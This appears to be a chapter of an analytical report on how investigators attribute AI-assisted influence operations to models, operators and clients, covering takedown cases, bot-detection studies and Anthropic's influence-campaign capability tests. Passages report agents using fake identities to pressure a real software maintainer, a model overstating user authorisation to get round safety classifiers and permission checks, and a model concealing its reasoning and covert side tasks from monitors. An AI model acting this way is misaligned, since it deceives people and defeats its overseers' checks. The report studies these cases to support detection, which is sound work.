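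Investigators can strengthen a finding of automation by combining signs that have different causes. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where software can advertise paid tasks for people. Because a person can also post through an API, the study looked for bursts of posts, reused templates and callback addresses, to which a website sends results automatically. A callback address is useful evidence because someone filling in a form by hand would have little reason to supply one.

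Outsiders could read the instructions Moltbook gave its agents, which they can almost never do with an influence operation. Agents regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and identified six changes. Limits on posting had an immediate effect, but agents did not follow advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist. After the checklist was redesigned in March, daily posts halved. Anyone who saw only the posts might have thought that thousands of agents had independently started posting less.

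Timing can't reveal the standing instructions an owner has given an agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, although some owners give their agents much more latitude than others.

### Machine text that slips into public

Operations sometimes accidentally publish text that reveals how they produce their posts, as Bad Grammar did with AI refusal messages in 2024. Outsiders could infer from those messages that nobody had properly checked the text before it was posted, which they could not have learned from a posting schedule. Each kind of slip supports a different inference, and each has other possible explanations.

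| Text in a public post | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's refusal | A model was asked to write the post, and nobody reviewed the answer | A user imitating a bot as a joke |
| Part of a prompt | What the operator wanted the model to do | An invented prompt, planted to mislead |
| A software error message | Code was posting without supervision | A person copying the message by hand, or a fake |
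| A password or access key | Which account the operator used, if the company that issued the key checks it | A stolen or invented key |
| The same odd phrase from many accounts | Shared instructions | Copying, or a template available to everyone |

An AI refusal message in a post doesn't show whether a person or a script published the post (the publication row of the decision table), because an inattentive employee can paste one into X as easily as a script can. Leaked access keys could be more useful to investigators. Zerhoudi and colleagues found some in Moltbook posts, but only the company that issued a key could identify its owner.

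Agents with many different owners can repeat the same wording because they share instructions. Before the outage, 17.2% of Moltbook posts mentioned "my human" or similar phrases. Li found the source in Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents describe how they had helped "your human". On an ordinary social network, thousands of accounts using such an unusual phrase might look like one coordinated campaign.

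The language of a post has also become a less reliable clue. Clumsy English helped outsiders notice some operations in 2024, but a model can correct it. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* describes operators who wrote their prompts in Russian and asked ChatGPT to remove any sign of Russian from the English comments. Readers on X, Facebook and LinkedIn saw only those comments, not the Russian prompts that OpenAI could see.

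### The "Russian troll" that ran out of credits

On 18 June 2024, an account on X that had been arguing with another user posted what looked like an error message. The message was in JSON, the format of the Claude network's persona files, and indicated that the account's credits for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had expired. It also included an instruction, written in Russian, to argue in English on Twitter in support of the Trump administration. To many readers, the post appeared to identify the operator, the goal and the use of AI.

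The post spread quickly. The Daily Dot reported that many users treated it as evidence of Russian interference in the coming US election, though others doubted it. In October, OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concluded that the message was fake and that the activity probably originated in the United States.

OpenAI gave several reasons. The text wasn't valid JSON, and it misnamed OpenAI's model. Anyone with some programming knowledge could have noticed both problems from the post alone. Neither is conclusive, because an operator's own badly written software might print a malformed message or use its own label for a model. OpenAI also said that its models had not generated the message, which it could establish only from its own records. That isn't conclusive by itself either, because error messages normally come from the surrounding software, not the model.

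The most informative evidence came from the account's earlier posts. OpenAI found that its models had written them for a user whose OpenAI account it then banned. In most cases the user had told the model to be argumentative, on subjects as varied as fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the Earth is flat, which doesn't look like a campaign for Trump. An outsider could not have seen these prompts. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight it gave each piece of evidence, or why it placed the user in the United States.

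People who called the account an AI bot were therefore partly right, because a model had written many of its arguments. But one post contained an insult about another user's mental capacity that the model hadn't written, so a person or some other software had changed the text before it went out. The fake error message misled readers about the account's operator and goal, the two things a leaked prompt seems to reveal most clearly.

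According to one screenshot, the original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and OpenAI placed the hoax at the upper end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), where the case first appeared, noted that none of its other case studies, which involved real uses of AI, had achieved as much social media reach or press interest as this faked sign of AI.

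### People and classifiers against adaptive bots

In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained classifier or a large enough crowd of users could recognise bots from their public behaviour when the bots changed that behaviour to avoid detection. They used data from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a social network built for research. The organisers recruited 225 people in the United States, of whom 86 took an active part, and added 80 bots.

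The bots promoted four causes, including a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The software that controlled them was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. It was rewarded when bots won followers or shifted other accounts' sentiment, and penalized when a detector suspended them. In the decision table, it would belong in the engagement and timing row, since it determined when a bot posted, liked, followed or did nothing. It was not a language-model agent like those in Anthropic's cases, so the results may not apply to those cases.

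At the end of each day, participants reported the accounts they thought were bots. Nobody told them whether they were right, and they didn't improve measurably over the five days. On the first day they made five reports, all wrong. They never reported 38 of the 80 bots.

The table below shows three scores for each method. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that were bots, and recall is the share of all bots that the method flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

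| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' reports, giving more weight to better reporters | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
| BotBuster, a classifier trained on older data | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.582 |
| Llama 70B, a language model, before training on the experiment | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.484 |
| Llama 70B after training on the experiment | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
| Weighted combination of classifiers | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
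| Weighted combination of classifiers and people | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

Training on accounts from the experiment helped much more than adding people did. An investigator facing a new operation would not have such examples, so the scores from before this training are the more realistic guide. People and classifiers tended to flag different accounts, which explains why combining them helped.

La Gatta and colleagues report a higher F1 of 0.801 for another way of combining people and classifiers. That figure must be wrong, because they give the same method a precision of 0.741 and a recall of 0.746, and F1 can't be higher than both. The comparison between 0.745 and 0.761 is more reliable, and it shows a small gain.

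The scores would also be worse on an ordinary platform. One detector called every account a bot and had a precision of 0.513, so about half the accounts in that comparison must have been bots. At that proportion, the best combination in the table wrongly flagged roughly one person in ten. If 50 of a platform's 1,000 accounts were bots, a method with the same error rates would catch 34 of them and wrongly flag 95 people, so about three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to real users.

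The participants had to decide only whether an account was a bot, which is easier than deciding who controls one. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) comes closer to the harder problem. It describes a four-week student contest in which 108 teams built bots to influence a fictional election, alongside 4,000 characters that the organisers ran with language models. Afterwards, 40% of the 69 contestants who answered a survey thought they could distinguish rival teams' bots from the organisers' characters. The survey measured their confidence, not their accuracy, and they had just spent a month working with such bots.

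### What Graphika could establish from outside

A July 2026 case study from Graphika, a social media analytics firm, shows how much can be learned from public evidence. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 channels and accounts on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites. About half used a recurring cast of AI-generated commentators to discuss world affairs and finance. More than 140 YouTube channels carried deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of real journalists, academics and business leaders.

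The evidence that these accounts had something in common is fairly good. The same invented faces recurred in videos with similar templates and topics, and one face appeared on 154 channels. Accounts also promoted the same videos. Sadek and Turner judged that the accounts likely shared a system for making and promoting the content. They did not claim that the accounts belonged to one network, and they could not identify the operators.

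That caution is justified, because public posts would look much the same whether one operator created all the channels, a company sold the same faces and templates to many customers, or unrelated people copied a format that attracted views. The AI labels on most of the YouTube videos don't help distinguish these explanations, since they disclose how someone made a video, not who made it or why.

The motive is uncertain too. Criticism of the West and praise for China recurred in the videos, which might suggest a political operation, but much of the commentary was factual and unbiased, and many videos discussed gold, silver and investment. Sadek and Turner thought some of the accounts might exist to make money from views. In the decision table, AI clearly belongs in the message row for the faces, but the goal, timing and review rows stay blank. YouTube's records of who received any advertising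 income would be a better guide to the goal than further study of the videos.

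## Whether a model could run a campaign without direction: tests and simulations

An investigator needs less evidence to believe that a model ran a campaign if models of the period were capable of running one. If none was, a report of an autonomous campaign probably has another explanation, such as a person whose work left no trace. Capability only makes the claim possible, so investigators still have to show that a model ran the campaign in question.

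An investigator's conclusion can depend heavily on their initial estimate of how likely a model-run campaign is. Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator finds a pattern ten times as likely if a model ran the campaign as if people did. An initial estimate of 1% should then rise to about 9%, and one of 20% to about 71%. Capability tests help to set the initial estimate, as does knowing whether the operator had a model without safeguards and any reason to trust it with the work.

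The relevant models are those that existed during the operation, so a test from September 2026 is weak evidence about a campaign from 2024. A model also needs less ability to handle one row of the decision table than to run a whole campaign. The Claude bot network of 2025, for example, delegated likes and replies to a model a year before Anthropic published its first test of full campaigns.

### Anthropic's test of whole campaigns

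Anthropic publishes test results for its models in system cards. The campaign test first appeared in April 2026, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners. In the test, the model works as an agent, using tools that imitate those of social media platforms, while simulated moderation and opposition hinder it.

In the first of two scenarios, a hypothetical user tells the model to run an astroturfing campaign (one that fakes grassroots opinion) to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the second, the user tells it to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each culture.

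Anthropic originally scored each scenario against 70 success criteria. One was posting at realistic times for a stated location, which belongs in the engagement and timing row. Another was changing the content in response to engagement data, which belongs in the review row. A model that did every task in the scenarios would be working at level five, where people set only the goal. The test can't show that a model would start a political campaign by itself, because the test's designers supply the political aim.

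The scores come from a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic uses this version because refusals would hide what the model can do. When Anthropic gave the same scenarios to the fully trained Mythos Preview, the model met almost none of the criteria because it generally refused from the start.

The version that matters for attribution depends on which model the operator could use. An ordinary Claude account gives access to the version that refuses. An operator who has removed the safeguards from another company's model has something closer to a helpful-only version, though it may be more or less capable than Claude. Most of the agent campaigns Frenkel and colleagues described reportedly ran without safeguards, so the helpful-only scores are the better comparison for them.

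### From Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8

The table shows the average share of the criteria that each helpful-only model met in the original test.

| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview needed "substantial human direction for most operational steps". It found that the model could not effectively manage personas and networks, coordinate content delivery, or carry out social engineering (manipulating people into trusting or helping an impostor) at scale without help. Independent evaluators' results were consistent with this. Given that evidence, a claim in early 2026 that a Claude model had run a whole campaign alone would have needed very strong support.

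Opus 4.8 met an average of about 51 of the 70 voter-suppression criteria, compared with about 42 for Mythos Preview. The score comes from nine simulations per scenario, three at each of three levels of obstruction by the simulated platforms. Anthropic still thought Opus 4.8 would need substantial human direction, but for "many" operational steps rather than most.

The improvement came mainly from how the model handled setbacks such as suspended accounts. Anthropic found a negligible difference in content quality and in how well the model carried out the basic tasks. Better handling of setbacks is more relevant to autonomy than better writing would have been, because a campaign has many steps and can fail at any of them.

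Suppose a campaign has twenty steps, each depending on the one before, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right. With nobody to repair its mistakes, it would finish about 12% of such campaigns. If it could recover from half its mistakes, it would finish about 36%. The figures are invented, and Anthropic's criteria are not a chain of this kind, but the example shows how a model can meet most of the criteria and still need a person to keep the campaign going.

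### A harder test and a score near its ceiling

Anthropic rebuilt the test before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, because platforms' defences and operators' methods had both become more sophisticated. In the new version, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model had to find a phone number and an email address to create an account. It could also now read replies to its own posts, and in some runs the simulated operator changed the campaign's objective partway through. The difficulty levels now differed in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

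| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These scores can't be converted into the earlier percentages. Opus 4.8 was tested on both versions, and it did better on voter suppression than on the other scenario in the first version but worse in the second. The model had not changed, so the reversal must come from the new environment, the new scoring, or variation between runs.

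Anthropic described Opus 5 as "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" and said that, like Opus 4.8, it needed substantial human direction for many steps. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reached a different conclusion about Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with "Tier 2", the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation.

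A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 requires a model to run deceptive operations from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

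Anthropic classed the Tier 2 result as inconclusive for two reasons. Mythos 5.1 appeared to be at or near the highest score the simulation could usefully measure, and the simulated targets could not show whether a real person would come to trust the model or go on believing what it had told them. Anthropic accepted that the helpful-only model had "operational capability in running influence campaigns" but not that it would be effective against real humans.

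The distinction is sensible, but attribution depends on who made the decisions, whether or not anyone was persuaded. On this evidence, it is no longer implausible that a model managed the daily work of a campaign in September 2026, provided the operator had a comparable model that would carry out the task.

Outsiders cannot easily check where Anthropic drew the line, because its account of the test does not give the score at which the Tier 2 range begins. Opus 5 scored 26.0 in the polarisation scenario and was "well below" what an autonomous operation would need, while Mythos 5.1 scored 28.5 and was within the range. The gap in voter suppression was larger, at six points, so that scenario may explain why the two models were classified differently. The scores are also medians, which do not show how much the eight attempts varied. This variation matters because a model whose campaigns are sometimes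 disastrous needs more supervision than one whose campaigns are consistently average.

The 10% limit on oversight is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the share of actions a person approves, the share of working hours, or the share of decisions. An operator who approves one post in twenty but rewrites the standing instructions every morning would be below the limit if it refers to actions, and perhaps far above it if it refers to decisions.

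Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model's helpful-only version was better than Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated covert operation, and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. More than one model has therefore scored high, although both results come from the same developer's test.

### What the released models refuse

The fully trained versions of these models refused both scenarios, which openly describe a breach of Anthropic's rules. Real operators often ask for something that looks more ordinary, such as fifty tweets about electricity prices. Anthropic's tests on election-related requests better indicate how Claude responds when the purpose is less obvious.

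In one of these tests, Mythos 5.1 received 300 separate requests that broke Anthropic's rules and responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them. Another test uses twelve scenarios, including building psychological profiles of voters and spreading fabricated election claims, in which a simulated user gradually asks for more over a longer conversation. Anthropic judged 90% of Mythos 5.1's responses in this test appropriate, with a margin of error of five percentage points.

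Some refusals still included information that could help the user. A user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1, in different ways, for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but one reply described how to construct such a list, which Anthropic acknowledged might make the task easier. By contrast, Opus 5 refused to write tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, because the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in extended conversations about influence operations.

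These safeguards probably affect who makes the decisions in an operation as well as whether it goes ahead. If Claude refuses to run a campaign but will write parts of it, the operator has to divide up the work, decide what to ask for next and put the pieces together, which keeps more of the planning with people. An investigator who finds an unmodified Claude model doing only piecemeal work therefore can't conclude that the model was incapable of more. An operator with an unrestricted model of similar ability might have delegated much more.

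### What a simulated audience leaves out

In Anthropic's test, Claude also plays the people whom the campaign targets. Claude may find arguments convincing because they resemble what it would write, or it may recognise a manipulative message that a tired person would miss. The scores could therefore overstate or understate a campaign's success with real people.

A simulated citizen also has no experience outside the exercise. A real person who sees a false claim about a polling station could call a cousin who works there, ignore the post because of a football match, or repeat it to thousands of followers for reasons unrelated to how well the model wrote it. The simulation can include such events only if its designers think of them or the model generates them.

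The simulated platforms are also simpler than real ones. Anthropic's environment can ban accounts and limit how often they post, but a real company may also connect a new operation with one it removed two years ago, or receive a tip from a competitor. Opus 4.8's success at recovering from simulated suspensions is some evidence that it could keep a campaign running, but weaker evidence that it could do so for months on X or Facebook.

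### Agents that know who is on their side

Anthropic's test puts one model in charge of a campaign, but several agents might instead coordinate among themselves with nobody in charge. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, using a simulated social network in which one group of language-model agents took part in an influence operation and another stood in for ordinary users.

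The researchers compared three regimes. In the simplest, the operation's agents shared a goal. In the next, they also knew which other agents shared it. In the most structured, they deliberated together and voted on what to do.

To measure coordination, Orlando and colleagues calculated the network's density, which is the share of possible connections between accounts that actually exist, and its clustering, which is high when the accounts connected to one account are also connected to each other. They also examined how often agents returned one another's attention, how similar their narratives were, whether they amplified posts at the same time, and how quickly they took up a hashtag and how long they kept using it.

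Coordination increased on these measures as the regimes became more structured. Telling agents who their teammates were, without a meeting or shared plan, increased coordination almost as much as letting them deliberate and vote.

This makes coordinated posts weaker evidence of a human coordinator. If twelve accounts share one another's posts within minutes, each account's agent may have had a list of allies and decided separately to support them. In that case, people chose the goal and the team members, but the models' decisions produced the coordination.

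Prompts would help show whether a model had acted without direction. If a prompt told it to share a particular post at nine o'clock, somebody else had made that decision. A prompt that listed friendly accounts without giving orders would leave more for the model to decide. In the 2025 bot network, for example, Claude could have coordinated the accounts even while handling one persona at a time, if each prompt had named the other bots.

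Orlando and colleagues gave the agents their goal and decided which of them belonged to the operation, so the simulation doesn't establish that agents would form a political movement without people. "Emergent" describes how the agents worked together after that. The ordinary users were also language models, so this study, like Anthropic's, is limited as evidence about persuading people.

### Does any known operation count as a "malicious AI swarm"?

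*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a more autonomous kind of operation, the malicious AI swarm, as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions. The agents have persistent identities and memory. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses. They need little human oversight, and they can operate across platforms.

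The table compares the definition with the three cases closest to it. The entries for the agents described by Frenkel and colleagues depend on unnamed sources.

| Condition | Claude bot network, 2025 | MEK-aligned network, 2026 | Agents described by Frenkel and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identities and memory | Yes: stored personas with engagement histories | Yes: memory files kept between sessions | Fake accounts reported; memory unknown |
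| Coordination with varied content | Partly: shared narratives in different voices, but coordination by Claude is unproven | Partly: shared doctrine, with code probably handling Instagram schedules | Coordinated messages reported; variety unknown |
| Adaptation in real time | Partly: a separate choice for each post | Partly: replies in live conversations | Unknown |
| Little human oversight | Unknown | No for publishing; unknown for conversations | Yes, according to the sources |
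| Operation across platforms | Yes: X and Facebook | Yes: Telegram and Instagram | Unknown |

None of the three operations has been shown to meet all five conditions. The bot network and the MEK-aligned network each clearly meet two, and the evidence is weakest on oversight, the condition that matters most for a claim of autonomy. The Bangladeshi video operation had little oversight, but its schedule could not adapt. Memory, conversations and low supervision each come from a different operation, so together they do not show that a swarm already exists.

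Unknown entries are not evidence that a condition was absent. The bot network might meet the definition if Anthropic published records showing that people rarely intervened and that Claude considered the other accounts' behavior. Even then, meeting the definition would not establish who had chosen the political goal.

### A deception that reached a real person

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer, a person who looks after a piece of software and decides which changes to accept. The maintainer turned them down. The case involved some of the methods of an influence operation, since the agents hid who they were to affect somebody's decision.

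A case like this is better evidence that a model chose to deceive than most takedown reports are, because the logs are complete. The people running a test know what task they set and can record each instruction, message and tool use, so they can check whether anyone told the agents to pose as other people. If nobody did, and nobody approved the messages before they were sent, the agents chose deception as a way to complete their task. A developer investigating a real operation rarely has such a complete record.

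Even complete logs are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can compare that reasoning with the actions that follow. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

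While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own, so in the decision table the goal would still be the user's.

The conditions of a test limit what it can show about ordinary use. Anthropic and the Institute disclosed unauthorised actions against real systems, and TechSpot reported that the Claude models involved had been working under unusually permissive cybersecurity conditions. A model that deceives someone under such conditions might refuse to for an ordinary customer, but an operator could create permissive conditions on purpose.

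The pressure on the maintainer was aimed at one person's decision about software, not at public opinion or an election, and it arose from a test rather than from a client's political interests. However, its target was a real person, unlike in Anthropic's campaign test and the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, where language models played every target. The deception failed, but one refusal is far too little to estimate how often such an approach would work.

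## Naming the people behind an operation

A developer can ban an account without knowing who was using it. To name the people behind an operation, investigators have to connect the account to the person or team running it, then to the organisation they work for, and finally to that organisation's client. Each step needs its own evidence, so a takedown report can have strong evidence about which company ran an operation but none about who paid for it.

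### From an account to a client

Investigators can be wrong even about who is using an account. In one of Anthropic's cyber cases, hackers stole a company's API keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who assumed that the key's registered owner was using it would have wrongly blamed the company.

Linking an operator to an organisation often depends on the office work the operator gives the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation named High Five, whose users had ChatGPT write thousands of short comments about Philippine politics, mostly praising President Marcos. They also had it write sales pitches describing five TikTok channels they had created to promote his agenda. OpenAI connected the activity to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, but referred to its client only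 as a "presumed current client", without giving a name. Praise for a president doesn't show that his office paid for it. A party or a wealthy supporter might have paid, or the company might have built the channels to impress future customers.

The evidence that would identify a client is usually in a contract, a bank transfer or a phone call, which a model developer doesn't see. The client may never use the model. Anthropic notes that hiring a commercial firm also gives clients plausible deniability. A developer can sometimes learn more if the operator writes down the client's name, as in the doctrine file that listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of Deadshot's work.

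### Ranking the evidence

The table lists kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement about each kind taken alone, not a published standard.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How easily someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records or contracts confirmed by a bank or another outside party | Who the client is | With difficulty, though a client can pay through a middleman |
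| Control of shared infrastructure, such as one hosting account behind many sites | That one operator runs them all | With difficulty, unless someone steals the account |
| Account data: sign-up, payment and connection records | Who used the account, and roughly where | Partly: VPNs, foreign phone numbers and stolen keys all mislead |
| Internal documents that match the operation's behaviour | That the writer knows the operation from inside | Only by someone who has studied the operation closely |
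| A user's own statements to the model | Employer, role and location | At no cost, but few users have a reason to |
| Near-identical posts within minutes | A common source or publishing system | Fairly easily, with a script that copies posts |
| Language and working hours | A likely region or community | Easily |
| Logos and branded footers | Very little alone | In seconds |
| Who benefits from the message | Possible clients | By anyone who posts the same message |

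Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they come from independent sources. A user who lies about working for a ministry can also put the ministry's logo on a document, so the logo doesn't confirm the claim. A forger also has little reason to plant a clue that no one will see. Thousands of people could see the fake error message posted in 2024, whereas a false clue in a ChatGPT conversation is useful only if OpenAI finds and believes it. Private evidence is therefore somewhat more trustworthy, although operators who read takedown reports now know that developers look for it.

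### A performance review: Sneer Review

OpenAI's 2025 report also covers a network it called Sneer Review and judged likely to have originated in China. Its users prompted mainly in Chinese and had ChatGPT write comments for TikTok and X. Typically, one account posted a comment and several others replied, which made it look like a conversation. The name comes from a campaign against *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese-themed game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The network generated dozens of critical comments about the game, then a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

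The same ChatGPT accounts produced internal paperwork, including a performance review that described how the operation had been set up and run. The review covered timelines, target platforms and routine maintenance, which started with logging into each account to check its activity. OpenAI compared the review with the network's social media activity and found a close match.

This description came from accounts that had also generated the comments, so whoever wrote it had access to the operation's tools as well as knowledge of its methods. The description alone would not show that access, because a careful observer could have described the network's public behaviour from outside. Together with its source, it is good evidence that the users belonged to the operation and reported to somebody, and it suggests that people managed the fake accounts by hand. Like Dark Clark's internal reports, it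 would be much weaker evidence that the operation succeeded.

OpenAI had two clues about the institution involved, and they pointed to separate bureaucracies, propaganda and policing. One user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, which OpenAI could not verify. The other clue was an essay, in the style of an official police text, on how members of China's public security organisations should cultivate self-discipline. The users may have worked for one bureaucracy and written for the other, somebody may have been helping a friend with an essay, or the claim about the Propaganda Department may be false. On this evidence, OpenAI was right to name neither institution as the operator.

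Two of the network's TikTok videos had a combined 25,000 likes, and tweets by its main account typically had around 10,000 views. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three if those figures were authentic, and said it would lower the rating if more evidence suggested they weren't. It had reason to doubt them because the network had generated 220 comments for a video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film, and TikTok displayed 199.

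### Users who named their employers: GTG-34001

Anthropic tied three Claude accounts to three Iranian state propaganda institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), part of the culture ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The accounts' users had Claude write campaign plans and compile databases of people to target, including foreign officials and Iranian opposition figures.

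Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. But in conversation they repeatedly told Claude their location, institution and job. This openness made some sense, because they had taken their precautions to get past the block, not to hide from the model. A model can also write a better plan for a ministry if it knows which ministry the plan is for.

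Users can lie about their jobs, sometimes because they hope a model will be more helpful to an official. Many of the documents had institutional branding in their footers, but that adds little evidence, for the reason given above. The user of the Bina account also had Claude write as a spokesperson for the Revolutionary Guards, so the group was clearly willing to use someone else's authority.

Anthropic therefore looked for confirmation elsewhere. Public sources corroborated the roles of the Mashhad command room's commander and chief strategist. The two also ran a content factory called Manjanegh ("Catapult"), in which dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under invented personas. Such sources can show that a named official exists and does this kind of work, but they can't show that the official was using the account, because an impostor could use a real person's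 name. Account data can help establish who was using it. Anthropic used both kinds of evidence to link the Bina account to a director-level official, so this is the best supported of the three attributions, based on what Anthropic has published.

It is still unclear whether ministers directed the work. The ICCO account produced ministerial documents, including a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral, but officials sometimes write plans that no minister has requested or will read. Anthropic says each user worked "within or on behalf of" an institution, which leaves open whether they were employees or contractors. Anthropic rated the activity Category Three after finding the content on several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service.

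### Seventy news sites and an unknown client: LKM Company

The operation that Anthropic labels GTG-54002 published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms. Claude wrote some of the articles and rewrote others from real journalism, and they ran under the bylines of invented reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the material.

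The operator had registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them all behind a single deployment, which is one installation on a hosting service. A shared deployment is much stronger evidence of a common operator than a shared server, because one customer controls everything in a deployment, while thousands of unrelated businesses can rent space on the same server. Anthropic used an identifier for the deployment to connect the sites to one operator account.

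The timing of the articles supports the same conclusion. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions. On its own, this would show only that the articles had a common source, because newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency can also publish the same story within minutes. The timing is useful here because the deployment had already connected the sites.

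Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. Anthropic's case study gives far more detail on how the sites were connected to each other than on how they were connected to LKM, so readers have to take the link to LKM largely on trust.

The evidence leads to the agency but not to its clients. The network backed different political sides in different countries and sometimes rewrote one story in opposite directions for different audiences, which suggests several customers, or no customer with a consistent ideology. The best clue to a client is the DRC coverage, which typically supported the Congolese government on Rwanda and on mineral deals. In the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts also had ties to the DRC. But Anthropic counted 318 articles on the subject, less than 4% of the total. The Congolese government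 would have liked this coverage, but a mining investor or a political donor might have liked it too.

Anthropic thought that one or more customers with a stake in the conflict might be involved, but it could not confirm who had commissioned the work and found no evidence that a government was directing it. LKM's invoices might settle the matter. The operation reached Category Two, and there was little sign that real readers had noticed it.

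### The International Burke Institute: a contested finding

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The institute is best known for an index that it says measures the sovereignty of almost 200 countries. Šlerka (2026) notes in *International Burke Institute* that the index ranks Russia fourth, behind the United States, China and Switzerland. OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia and that the institute appeared to be the core of a covert operation. The institute denies this.

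Strong evidence shows that the institute misrepresents itself. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website that were linked to named experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. Its real authors included Kate Hooper of the Migration Policy Institute, and the website replaced Howell's name with Hooper's after OpenAI's report, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. The institute also listed experts who had died before it was founded.

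Some of the living people on the list denied any connection. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reports that the institute claimed at least three current or former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, and that none had heard of it. She also reports that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, denied being a partner, although the institute's website still listed it as one. Outsiders could make these checks without ChatGPT records, but evidence that a think tank is fraudulent doesn't establish that it is Russian.

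The institute mainly argued that third parties' use of its name or publications is not, in itself, evidence of coordination or funding. This is true in general, because anyone can promote a website without asking its owner, but it doesn't account for all of OpenAI's evidence. Some of the posts written with ChatGPT came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and the institute's Substack account published generated replies asking people to follow it. An independent supporter would not normally have access to the institute's accounts. The institute could still claim that someone else created those accounts in its name, and OpenAI calls them official without explaining how it established that.

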